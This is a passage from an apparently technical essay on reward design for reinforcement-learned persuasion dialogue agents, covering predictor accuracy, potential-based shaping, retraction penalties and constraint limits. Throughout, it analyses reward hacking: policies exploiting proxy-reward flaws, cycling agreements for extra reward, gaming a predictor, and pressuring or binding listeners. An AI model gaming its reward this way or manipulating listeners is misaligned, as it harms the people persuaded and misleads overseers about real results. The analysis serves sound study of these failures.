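where $r_i$ is the true reward for conversation $i$, $\hat r_i$ is the prediction and $\bar r$ is the average reward. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For a well-calibrated predictor, the square root of $R^2$ is the correlation between predictions and true values.

| Predictor | Average error | $R^2$ | Implied correlation |
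|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Donation | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.39 |
| Change of mind | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.25 |

Zeng and colleagues also ran permutation tests, which check whether a predictor does better than it would if the outcomes were shuffled among the conversations. The donation and change-of-mind predictors passed, but the agreement predictor did not. They conclude from the upward slopes in their plots that all three predictors capture meaningful relationships, but their test doesn't support this for agreement.

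Equal weights on agreement and donation therefore don't give the two terms equal influence. A well-calibrated predictor with little information predicts values close to the average, so its term hardly changes the reward. Judging from the reported errors, the agreement term would typically move the reward by about 0.04 and the donation term by about 0.08, so the policy would learn mostly from predicted donations.

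A weak predictor also limits how much the policy can improve. Suppose the policy picks the strategy with the highest predicted reward. If predictions and true values are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is $\rho$ times the gain from a perfect predictor, which is 39 percent for the donation predictor and 12 percent for agreement. These figures are probably too high. The correlations come from comparing whole conversations, which differ partly because some listeners are more generous than others. Choosing a strategy requires predicting how the same listener would respond to different strategies, and a predictor could identify generous listeners without being able to do that.

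More simulated conversations would not solve the problem, because a fixed predictor makes the same error every time it scores the same text. For example, a predictor could learn from the human conversations that donation instructions predict donations, even if persuaders give them only after someone has decided to donate. A policy trained on its scores would then give everyone the instructions, which would increase the predicted reward but not the amount donated.

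The correlation may also change once training begins. The donation predictor reached a correlation of 0.39 on conversations produced by human persuaders, and a policy trained to raise the predictor's score will produce different conversations. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared programs early in training with programs that had reached their highest score on a flawed reward. The programs exploited the flaws even where the flawed reward and the true one had a clear positive correlation.

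The true reward can still improve when the correlation is low. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a lower bound on that improvement and proves that, however low the correlation, the bound can be positive in at least some decision problems. The proof doesn't establish whether charity appeals are among them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one, so that the policy can't rely on the errors of any single reward. Zeng and colleagues could try something similar with little extra work, because their cross-validation already produces five versions of each predictor. They could reward the policy with the lowest of the five scores.

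### When a classifier supplies the reward

*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers and other automatic scores to train a program that sells car insurance. At each turn, a *selector* chooses which of four specialised models to use. These models identify a suitable persuasion strategy, the customer's intent, important insurance terms and the customer's mood. Another model then uses their output to write the reply.

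Reinforcement learning trains only the selector. Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores: fit with a persuasion strategy (0.15), fit with the customer's intent (0.15), relevance (0.20), lack of repetition (0.15) and a language model's rating of the reply (0.35). The reward does not include whether the customer buys insurance.

The strategy score is

$$R_1 = \sum_p P_p(u)\,S_p(y) + \lambda \max_p S_p(y).$$

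Here $P_p(u)$ is a classifier's probability that the customer's utterance $u$ belongs to strategy $p$, and $S_p(y)$ measures how closely the program's reply $y$ resembles typical utterances labeled with that strategy.

The reward applies the classifier to the customer's turns, but customers don't use sales strategies, and the strategy labels in the training data describe the agent's turns. Kirti and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but defend the score as a practical approximation, calling it a "soft alignment signal" that encourages the selector to anticipate a suitable strategy.

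The approximation probably works when the customer's topic suggests the right reply. A customer who asks about the company's reputation may sound like an agent making a credibility appeal, which is a sensible reply. But a customer who complains about sentimental advertising might sound like an agent making an emotional appeal, and the score would favour a sentimental reply. The classifier's 82 percent accuracy on strategy labels is weak evidence of how well it works on customers. The second part of the score has a different weakness, because it rewards a reply for resembling any strategy, whatever the customer said.

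During training, the conversation always continues with the agent's recorded reply, so the selector's choice has no effect on later turns. Each turn is a separate decision, and the selector can't learn to ask a question now to make a better offer later. Kirti and colleagues chose the weights of the five scores by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The chosen weights, with 0.35 on the language model's rating, had a perplexity of 3.91723, while a quite different set, with 0.20 on that rating, had 3.91726. This difference is too small to be much reason for choosing one set over the other, and perplexity does not measure persuasion.

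Annotators preferred the resulting replies, rating the persuasiveness of a small Llama model at 4.36 out of 5 with the full system, compared with 2.46 after ordinary training on the same dialogues. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show what the strategy score contributed. When Kirti and colleagues removed the score from another model's training, its replies imitated the reference replies less closely, as measured by shared words.

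The design limits the damage a bad score can do. Reinforcement learning can change only which of the 16 combinations of models the selector uses. It never adjusts the wording directly, so the system can't learn odd phrases that happen to score well.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add process rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, such as the estimated chance that the listener will donate. On each turn, the program receives an extra reward for the change in potential:

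$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is safe in every MDP.

In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment that shows why the subtraction matters. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A persuader that earns a reward whenever the listener warms to the charity, and loses nothing when the listener cools, could similarly learn to raise and settle the same doubt repeatedly. With potential-based shaping, the persuader would lose the reward it had gained once the listener cooled again.

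Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a conversation with $N$ steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The persuader can affect $\Phi(s_N)$, the potential of the final state, but not $\Phi(s_0)$, which is set before it acts. The final state's potential can therefore change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one final state has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With little discounting, the shaped reward is higher for the second state.

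The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever the conversation ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally subtracts each added potential on the next step, but no step follows the final state. In a conversation with a turn limit, any state can be the last, so the rule applies to whichever state the conversation stops in.

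The following example uses five decisions and no discounting. The potential is the listener's estimated chance of donating.

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Extra reward | | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The extra rewards add up to −0.2, as they would in any conversation that starts at 0.2. If a donation earns 1 point, the persuader's total is 0.8 when the listener donates and −0.2 when the listener doesn't. The difference is still the 1 point for the donation, but the learner gets immediate feedback that its first move helped and its second did not.

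The same method would keep the program from being rewarded twice for an early yes. If agreement has a potential of 1, the program gains 1 point when the listener agrees, gets nothing while the agreement stands, and loses 1 point when the listener withdraws or the dialogue ends.

Potential-based reward shaping would also make a weak reward predictor less harmful. Zeng and colleagues could use their donation predictor as the potential and give the true reward only for the final result. A poor predictor might then slow training, but it could not change which policy is best. For simulated listeners, the final result would still be a stated donation.

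This guarantee covers the best possible policy, but a short training run may not find it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. A designer who keeps updating the predictor, reuses stored rewards or rescales rewards during training has to check whether the guarantee still holds.

### Asking the listener model

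In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues reward changes in a simulated listener's beliefs. They call their training method PROBE-RPO and the simulated listeners' environment PersuArena.

PersuArena's 120 test scenarios cover health care, financial advice, workplaces, education and personal relationships. In one of them, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade Marcus Webb, a senior doctor, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped develop. Webb's unit had two undisclosed complications linked to the protocol, and he secretly fears that a change would reopen the review. The officer's strongest argument is that the administration requires the change, but any hint of this makes Webb more resistant.

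Each listener resists for one of four reasons: a firm belief, a feeling that the proposal threatens their identity, an objection to being pressured, or conflicting motives. The persuader isn't told which. The language model playing the listener is told that pressure increases resistance, that trust is easier to lose than to gain, and that a strategy permanently stops working if it is used more than twice without progress. PersuArena keeps no numerical record of trust or resistance, so these effects depend on how well the model follows its instructions.

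#### Three yes-or-no questions

After each reply, the training program copies the conversation and uses the copy to ask the listener model whether the persuader has understood what worries the listener, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. The program reads the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" and then discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation.

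For each question $k$, the score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", which lies between −1 and 1. The belief $B_t$ is the average of the three scores, and the process reward is half the change in belief:

$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}, \qquad B_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} s_{t,k}, \qquad r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Liu and colleagues reward the change because rewarding the level would pay the persuader for a listener who was receptive from the start.

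The answers tend to flip from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". In one scenario, a lab manager wants an important result repeated before publication, and the research leader dislikes pressure. The whole conversation earned 1.00 points, but the first two turns hardly changed the answers. On the third, the manager proposed a concrete 30-day plan without forms or committees, which earned 0.72. On the fourth, the manager left the terms to the research leader, which earned another 0.24.

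The process rewards telescope to $(B_T - B_0)/2$, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging the conversation. But Liu and colleagues don't set the final belief to zero, so this reward can change the best policy, as they acknowledge. It is higher for conversations that leave the listener feeling positive, whether or not the listener accepts.

The persuader receives a reward for the result: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for acceptance that depends on checking one outside fact, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A language-model judge adds between −2 and +2 points for the persuader's technique, such as asking about concerns before arguing.

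#### Comparing four attempts

For each training scenario, the persuader holds four conversations, and training compares their results. This is *group-relative* training. With $R_i$ as the outcome reward of conversation $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ as the group's average and standard deviation, the *advantage* of a conversation is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Training makes replies more likely if they come from conversations with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose, ignoring the judge's score, that one conversation in a group of four ends in acceptance (+3) and the other three end without a decision (−1 each). The successful conversation has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four end without a decision, every advantage is zero and the persuader learns nothing from them. When Liu and colleagues trained on outcome rewards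 alone, 21 percent of groups had identical rewards.

When all conversations in a group receive the same outcome reward, process rewards can still distinguish them. The program multiplies the process rewards by a weight $\lambda$. It then takes the weighted rewards from each turn onwards, relative to the group average, and adds them to that turn's advantage. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this provided a training signal in 83 percent of such groups.

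#### What the process reward added

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model with several rewards and tested each version on the 120 scenarios, with conversations of up to ten turns.

| Reward in training | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Process reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
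| Result only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Result and judge's score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Result, judge's score and process reward | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Training with the full reward led to full acceptance in 52.5 percent of test conversations, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained only on rewards at the end. That version was also trained with the judge's score, so the difference of 16.7 percentage points comes from adding the belief questions. The difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance variation between test conversations is unlikely to explain it. Most of the gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Rejections also rose, from 4.2 to 9.2 percent.

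The persuader trained with the process reward alone often made listeners more receptive without getting a firm commitment. It had the highest rate of conditional acceptance in the table and the lowest rate of full acceptance among the trained versions.

The weight of the process reward, $\lambda$, strongly affected full acceptance. After 60 training steps, full acceptance was 21.7 percent at $\lambda = 0$, 52.5 percent at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 25.0 percent at $\lambda = 1$. The best tested versions from each run reached 35.8, 52.5 and 30.0 percent, respectively.

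The fall at $\lambda = 1$ is plausibly due to the process reward barely distinguishing conditional from full acceptance. Listeners who accept conditionally have changed their beliefs almost as much as those who accept fully. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the process reward averaged 0.46 points for conditional acceptance and 0.48 for full acceptance. The best version at $\lambda = 1$ left listeners with the same average belief as the best version at $\lambda = 0.5$ but won full acceptance much less often.

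Liu and colleagues found the same conflict in individual moves. Of the 13 moves they examined, spelling out who would do what and when had the strongest positive association with acceptance and the strongest negative association with the process reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns had the strongest positive association with the process reward but no significant association with acceptance. A persuader that gives too much weight to the process reward may therefore keep asking open questions when it should propose a plan.

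The rise from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 0.5$ is harder to interpret. The run without process rewards was still improving, from 21.7 percent at step 60 to 35.8 percent at step 80, and Liu and colleagues don't report a later test of it, although training continued to about step 180. Some of the 16.7-point gap may therefore come from process rewards speeding up learning, and the gap could be smaller by the end of training. Each weight also had only one training run, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

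Success during training was a poor guide to choosing the weight $\lambda$. The run at $\lambda = 1$ reached the highest acceptance rate in training, 58 percent compared with 52 percent at $\lambda = 0.5$, but its best version did worst on the test scenarios. It is safer to compare weights by full acceptance on scenarios the persuader has not seen, and to use a separate set of scenarios for the final test.

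## What does a penalty for changes of mind do to the policy?

Many listeners who agree to donate in a charity conversation never do. Zeng and colleagues' reward function gives the program credit for the agreement, and its third term subtracts a penalty if the listener's actions don't match. The effect of such a penalty depends on its size and on how long after the agreement someone checks whether the listener kept it.

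### Broken promises and surprise gifts

Zeng and colleagues count changes of mind in both directions. A listener may agree to donate and then give nothing, which is a *retraction*, or may not agree and then donate anyway, which benefits the charity.

Retractions are common in PersuasionForGood. In the 300 hand-labelled conversations, 236 listeners agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Wang and colleagues also report that 7 gave more, so the other 119, about half, apparently gave what they had promised. Under Zeng and colleagues' definition, the 22 who gave less did not change their minds, so a listener who promises two dollars and gives one cent counts as consistent.

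Wang and colleagues don't count the surprise gifts, but their totals allow a rough estimate. In the whole collection, 54 percent of listeners donated, a rate that would give about 161 donors among the 300. Subtracting the 148 who agreed and then gave leaves about 13 surprise gifts among the 64 listeners who had not agreed. The sampling error is as large as the estimate, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to the high twenties. Even at the top of that range, retractions were about three times as common.

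Penalising both kinds of change has an odd effect on the reward. The table uses Zeng and colleagues' weights and assumes that a yes and a change of mind each count as 1, with donations in dollars.

| What the listener does | Agreement | Donation | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes, gives 35 cents | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Says yes, gives nothing | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Says no, gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
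| Says no, gives 35 cents | 0 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.06 |

The program still earns more from an empty promise than from an honest refusal. A surprise gift of 35 cents earns less than no gift, and only a gift of more than 50 cents would earn anything. A designer could fix the problem with surprise gifts by penalising only retracted promises. To make empty promises worthless, the penalty would have to be at least 0.4, which cancels the payment for the yes.

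The scale of the penalty is uncertain. The errors that Zeng and colleagues report for their change-of-mind predictor imply that the quantity it predicts has a standard deviation of about 0.77. A label that is either 0 or 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so they may have coded the label as −1 or 1, or measured the size of each change. If both agreement and changes of mind run from −1 to 1, the totals in the table change but stay in the same order.

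Much of the need for a penalty comes from rewarding verbal promises. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion*, by the same group, used a simpler reward that was zero on every turn until the last, when it equalled the predicted donation. If the prediction is accurate, an empty promise adds nothing to the reward, so training does not encourage the policy to seek one. A separate penalty would still make sense if retractions did harm beyond the missing money, for example because a charity had already budgeted for the pledge.

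### Working backwards from the last turn

An invented example with two turns shows how a penalty changes the choice of strategy. The persuader gains 1 point if the listener still agrees at the end and loses $c$ points for each retraction. The persuader can *press* the listener, which wins agreement with probability 0.6, but in each later period a listener who gave in to pressure withdraws permanently with probability 0.15. The persuader can instead *inform* the listener, which wins agreement with probability 0.3, and an informed listener who agrees never withdraws.

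Backward induction starts with the last turn. If the listener has not yet agreed,

$$Q_1(\text{press}) = 0.6, \qquad Q_1(\text{inform}) = 0.3.$$

The penalty does not appear in either value, because a listener who agrees on the last turn has no turn left to withdraw. Pressing is therefore the best last move, however large $c$ is.

On the first turn, a pressed listener who agrees may withdraw on the second. A listener who doesn't agree leaves the persuader with the last move, worth 0.6. The values are

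$$Q_2(\text{press}) = 0.6(0.85 - 0.15c) + 0.4(0.6) = 0.75 - 0.09c,$$
$$Q_2(\text{inform}) = 0.3 + 0.7(0.6) = 0.72.$$

The two are equal at $c = 1/3$. With a smaller penalty the persuader should press on both turns, and with a larger one it should inform first and then press. Any penalty above $1/3$ produces the same policy, whether it is 0.34 or 1,000. Recorded retractions fall to zero because the persuader now presses only on the second turn, where retractions aren't counted, but 42 of every 100 conversations still end with an agreement won by pressure.

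#### Five turns instead of two

The penalty has less effect in a longer conversation. The next table gives the value of each move when the listener has not yet agreed and there is no penalty. The horizon is five decisions, about as many as Zeng and colleagues' persuader makes.

| Decisions left | Press | Inform | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.914 | Inform |
| 4 | 0.698 | 0.878 | Inform |
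| 3 | 0.734 | 0.825 | Inform |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.720 | Press |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | Press |

Even without a penalty for retractions, the persuader informs for three turns and then presses for two. It informs first because an agreement won early by pressure has several turns in which to be withdrawn, and a withdrawn agreement earns no reward. A penalty above 1/3 changes only the fourth decision, from pressing to informing. Conversations reach that decision without an agreement 34 percent of the time, so in every 100 conversations the penalty prevents about three retractions but also reduces the number of standing agreements by about one. These figures assume that informing works as well the fourth time as the first, which is optimistic.

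This policy also depends on knowing how many turns remain, which Zeng and colleagues' state doesn't record directly. In the two-turn example, a program that can't tell the turns apart has to use the same move on both. Pressing twice is worth $0.75 - 0.09c$ and informing twice is worth 0.51, so it should keep pressing until $c$ reaches 8/3. A program with a turn counter would stop pressing first at one-eighth of that penalty.

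#### Looking after an agreement

In the example so far, the persuader has nothing useful to do once the listener agrees, but real fundraisers do. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, ran an experiment in which people could pledge a gift and later go back on it. When the researchers thanked those who had chosen to pledge, significantly fewer of them reneged.

Suppose that thanking a listener lowers the chance of withdrawal from 15 to 5 percent. The persuader can then press first and, if the listener agrees, spend the second turn on thanks. This is worth

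$$0.6(0.95 - 0.05c) + 0.4(0.6) = 0.81 - 0.03c.$$

Pressing first now scores higher than informing first until $c$ reaches 3, nine times the earlier threshold. The program would learn to give thanks even without a penalty, because each agreement it saves is worth 1 point. If a designer set $c$ to 1 to discourage pressure, the program would still press first and then give thanks.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia also argue that a pledge can be useful even when the donor may not honour it. People sort themselves by choosing whether to pledge, and a charity can use their choices to decide whom to approach later and how. Counting each retraction purely as a loss ignores this benefit, although a program that talks to each listener only once cannot use it.

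### Checking again after the conversation

The designer can also leave the penalty out and wait longer before counting agreements. Add one follow-up period to the two-turn example, in which the persuader does nothing but a pressed listener may still withdraw. The 1 point now depends on the agreement standing at the end of that period. On the last turn, pressing is worth $0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.51$ and informing is still worth 0.3. On the first turn, with $c = 0$,

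$$Q_2(\text{press}) = 0.6(0.85)^2 + 0.4(0.51) = 0.6375,$$
$$Q_2(\text{inform}) = 0.3 + 0.7(0.51) = 0.657.$$

Informing first is now better even without a penalty. Counting agreements later also corrects the estimate of the program's success rate. When the program presses on both turns, it appears to succeed in 75 percent of conversations at the time they end, but only about 64 percent of all these conversations still have an agreement one period later.

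Unlike any penalty for retractions during the conversation, a longer follow-up can also change the last move. After five further periods, 44 percent of agreements won by pressing survive. Pressing on the last turn is then worth 0.27, compared with 0.3 for informing, and the best policy never presses.

PersuasionForGood includes a short follow-up, because listeners chose their donations privately after the conversation. Lenders can track outcomes for much longer. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using a randomised experiment and a comparison around a cut-off in the lender's rules. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Handing borrowers over to human callers after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 percent less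 of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI may have been worse at getting promises that felt binding. If so, a reward for each promise to pay would have hidden part of the gap, because people can make a promise in the same words whether or not they feel bound by it. The AI callers date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap may no longer hold, but the value of tracking repayment for a year is a more lasting lesson for anyone designing a reward.

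#### Using a forecast instead of waiting

The simulation ends with the conversation, so Zeng and colleagues can't observe whether the listener later pays. They base the penalty on a forecast from the change-of-mind predictor instead.

A good forecast could influence even the last move. In the two-turn example, pressing on the last turn has a $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$ probability of producing an agreement that fails in the follow-up period. If the predicted penalty were subtracted from the reward immediately, pressing would be worth $0.6 - 0.09c$, and informing would be the better last move if $c$ exceeded 10/3.

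For the penalty to affect which strategy is best, the predictor must distinguish agreements that will fail from those that will last. Zeng and colleagues' predictor is too weak to do this reliably. It will often give both kinds similar scores, and the penalty then has little effect.

### Penalties that are too small or too large

A penalty smaller than the payment for agreement can make it profitable to lose an agreement and win it back. Suppose the program earns 0.4 each time a listener agrees and loses 0.2 each time one withdraws. A listener who agrees once and stays firm is worth 0.4. A listener who agrees, withdraws and agrees again is worth

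$$0.4 - 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.$$

A second round of withdrawal and agreement raises the total to 0.8. The program could learn this without any concept of a cycle. It might learn that asking for a larger sum right after a yes often makes the listener back out, and that returning to the original sum then gets a second yes. The charity receives no more than it would have from the first agreement, and the listener has to go through the request twice.

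Setting the penalty for a change of mind equal to the reward for an agreement removes the policy's gain from losing and regaining the same agreement. Potential-based shaping does this automatically. Another solution is to reward only agreements that still stand at the end of the dialogue.

It is hard to tell whether Zeng and colleagues' reward encourages such cycles. Their predictors score the dialogue, with no fixed reward for each event, so the result depends on how they score a conversation in which someone agrees, withdraws and agrees again. The cap on donation requests in their practice conversations also limits how often a cycle could appear in the training data.

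#### When it is safest never to ask

A very large penalty causes the opposite problem. Among the 236 listeners in PersuasionForGood who agreed, there were 148 donations and 88 retractions. If each donation pays 1 point and each retraction costs $c$, asking all of them is worth

$$148 - 88c,$$

which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 1.7. A program that can't tell in advance who will keep their word then does best by asking nobody. If none of these listeners would have given without a request, the charity loses all 148 donations. Retractions fall to zero as well, so a chart of changes of mind would show a complete success.

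In the two-turn example, the persuader never reaches this point because listeners never go back on agreements won by informing. But real listeners can go back on any promise, including one made after hearing only facts.

With some information about each listener, the program can be selective. Let $w$ be the probability that a particular listener will retract after agreeing. Winning that listener's agreement is worth $(1 - w) - wc$, so the program should ask only if

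$$w < \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

At $c = 1$, the policy should avoid listeners who are more likely than not to retract, and at $c = 3$, anyone whose risk of retracting is above 25 percent. A designer probably wants this behaviour from a penalty, but it requires a good estimate of $w$.

Personality may not predict which listeners will give a different amount from what they promised. Wang and colleagues tested whether the Big Five traits were associated with this mismatch. In their model, each extra point of agreeableness was associated with about 29 percent lower odds of a mismatch, the strongest association of the five. None of the five associations was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into them until more conversations have been labeled.

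### Setting a limit on retractions

To set a penalty, the designer has to decide how many donations would make up for one retraction. It may be easier to decide how many retractions are acceptable, and the constrained MDP introduced earlier lets the designer set that limit directly.

Suppose the limit in the two-turn example is 0.045 retractions per conversation, or 45 in every 1,000. Pressing first leads to 0.09 retractions and is worth 0.75 before any penalty. Informing first leads to none and is worth 0.72. Pressing first breaks the limit, and informing first leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy mixes the two by choosing one or the other with equal probability at the start of each conversation:

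$$0.5(0.09) + 0.5(0) = 0.045, \qquad 0.5(0.75) + 0.5(0.72) = 0.735.$$

Raising the limit slightly would let the program press first a little more often. Each additional retraction would add $0.03 / 0.09 = 1/3$ of a standing agreement. This ratio is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit, and it equals the penalty at which the two plans tie.

Replacing the limit on retractions with a fixed penalty, however, never makes the even mixture the only best policy. At a penalty of exactly 1/3, both plans and every mixture of them are equally good. With a slightly smaller penalty the program always presses first, which produces twice the permitted retractions, and with a slightly larger one it never presses first.

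A program that always picks the strategy with the highest Q-value, as Zeng and colleagues' program does in testing, can't choose between plans at random. If listeners vary, it could do better than random choice by pressing only those least likely to withdraw, but this again depends on a good estimate of each listener's risk of withdrawing.

#### When the listeners change

A limit and a penalty also respond differently to a new group of listeners. Suppose the designer has set the penalty at 0.5, so that the program informs first and causes no retractions during the conversation. The program then moves to listeners who are more reliable and withdraw with a probability of 10 percent per period instead of 15. Pressing first is now worth

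$$0.6(0.90 - 0.10c) + 0.24 = 0.78 - 0.06c,$$

or 0.75 at $c = 0.5$, compared with 0.72 for informing first. After retraining, the program presses first, and retractions rise from zero to 6 in every 100 conversations. They have gone up because the listeners became more reliable, which made pressure pay better.

With a limit of 0.045, the program would press first in three quarters of conversations. Retractions would stay at the limit, the policy would be worth 0.765, and the multiplier $c$ would rise from 1/3 to 1. A training program can find $c$ by trial and error, raising it while retractions are above the limit and lowering it while they are below.

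A limit on retractions also has drawbacks. A limit of zero acts like an enormous penalty, because only a program that never asks is certain to meet it. If the limit applies per conversation, a program with a high failure rate can still meet it by winning fewer agreements, so a designer may prefer to cap the share of agreements that are retracted. Both kinds of limit need an accurate count of retractions. If the count comes from a predictor that is too low on average, the program can meet the limit by the predictor's count but consistently exceed it with real listeners.

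### What happened when Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty

Zeng and colleagues' tests with and without listener traits, described earlier, also compared three rewards. These differed in whether they included the penalty and in whether they scored agreement at the level of *strategies*, presumably from labels such as "agree-donation", or *utterances*, from the listener's actual words.

| Reward | Agreement scored by | Donation term | Change-of-mind penalty |
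|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | Strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline 2 | Utterance | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline 3 | Strategy | Yes | No |

Baselines 1 and 3 differ only in the penalty, so comparing their totals over the 240 simulated conversations per setting gives the cleanest test.

Among the versions with traits, the one with the penalty had a lower predicted total for changes of mind than the one without it. It also had the highest predicted total for donations, followed by the version without the penalty. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces retractions after agreement and slightly improves donations.

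The two-turn example suggests how both could happen together. A penalty above 1/3 changes the policy so that the number of agreements standing at the end of the conversation falls from 75 to 72 in every 100, but the number standing one period later rises from about 64 to 66. A reward based partly on agreement encourages the program to press early, which reduces donations, and a penalty can undo some of that reduction.

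But the totals are weak evidence that this happened, because simulated listeners can't keep or break promises. The change-of-mind predictor supplied the penalty in training, and the same kind of prediction supplied the test score. A policy trained to reduce predicted changes of mind will usually reduce them. The result would look the same if the policy had learned to avoid phrases that the predictor associates with unreliable people, without making anyone more reliable.

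The measure also combines retractions with surprise gifts. A fall in the total could mean fewer broken promises, fewer unexpected donations, or fewer agreements of any kind. The slight rise in predicted donations makes it unlikely that the program had stopped asking, but it doesn't show how many of the changes were of each kind. Supporting the claim about retractions requires counting them separately.

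The order of the curves could also be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues give no error bars and don't report training each version more than once. Two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies, and that difference might be as large as the effect of the penalty.

Even with observed retractions, 240 conversations per version would detect only a large effect. If 79 percent of listeners agreed, as in the hand-labelled human conversations, each version would have about 190 agreements. The share of agreements that fail would have to drop from the human rate of 37 percent to about 24 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop to 32 percent would take around 1,400 agreements per version.

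#### Does pressure lead to retractions?

The example assumes that pressure wins more agreements but weaker ones. We can't confirm this from PersuasionForGood, mainly because its persuaders rarely applied open pressure. Petrova and colleagues found that threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up only 0.2 percent of persuader turns, or about 20 turns. A predictor trained on these conversations has almost no examples from which to learn what follows open pressure.

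Guilt is the nearest common substitute. Petrova and colleagues scored the sentiment of the listener's next reply after each strategy, from −1 to 1. The average was 0.37 over all strategies and 0.02 after an attempt to induce guilt. Replies were negative 27 percent of the time after guilt, compared with 7.5 percent after an offer of reciprocity. Petrova and colleagues connect this with *reactance*, the tendency to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

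If guilt works this way, it would lose the persuader agreements immediately, unlike pressing in the example, so training would discourage it even without a penalty for changes of mind. The lower donation rate in conversations with guilt doesn't show whether fewer of those listeners agreed or more of them broke their word. Researchers could separate the two for the 300 labelled conversations, because Wang and colleagues' labels record who agreed and the donation records show who gave. If guilt is as common there as in the whole collection, only about 30 of those conversations contain it, which is enough to detect a very large difference in broken promises but not a moderate one.

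## Which changes in a listener are unwanted, and can they be measured?

A listener might promise two dollars to Save the Children, then remember that the rent is due and give nothing. The charity loses two dollars, but the listener may have made a better decision once nobody was waiting for an answer. A penalty for retractions treats this the same as a promise broken through carelessness. Before penalising unwanted changes, a designer has to decide whether "unwanted" means unwanted by the persuader, the listener or someone else.

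Zeng and colleagues describe the strategies that their reward produces as "ethically aligned". There is some justification for this, because penalising retractions reduces the persuader's reward for insincere agreement. A listener who says yes only to end the conversation gains nothing from agreeing, so a persuader that stops seeking such promises saves both sides some trouble.

The objection is that a persuader can prevent retractions either by seeking agreement from people who mean it or by making the others feel bound. In the earlier two-turn example, thanking listeners cut withdrawals from 15 to 5 percent. Telling them that a child is now counting on their money might reduce withdrawals just as much, in which case the two moves would have the same Q-value. To distinguish them, the program could offer every listener an easy way to withdraw, count only the agreements that remain after the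 offer, and apply no penalty when someone accepts it.

A penalty could target at least four changes in a listener, including retractions. Each needs a measure and a baseline, and a policy can satisfy each measure while still causing the unwanted change.

| Target | Quantity measured | Baseline | How a policy could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn commitments | Mismatch between words and actions | What the listener said earlier | Make people feel bound |
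| False beliefs | Distance between beliefs and facts | Beliefs before the conversation | Offset a useful lie with unimportant truths |
| Altered preferences | Change in how much the listener values an outcome | Initial preferences, or those the listener would have had anyway | Change preferences that the measure doesn't cover |
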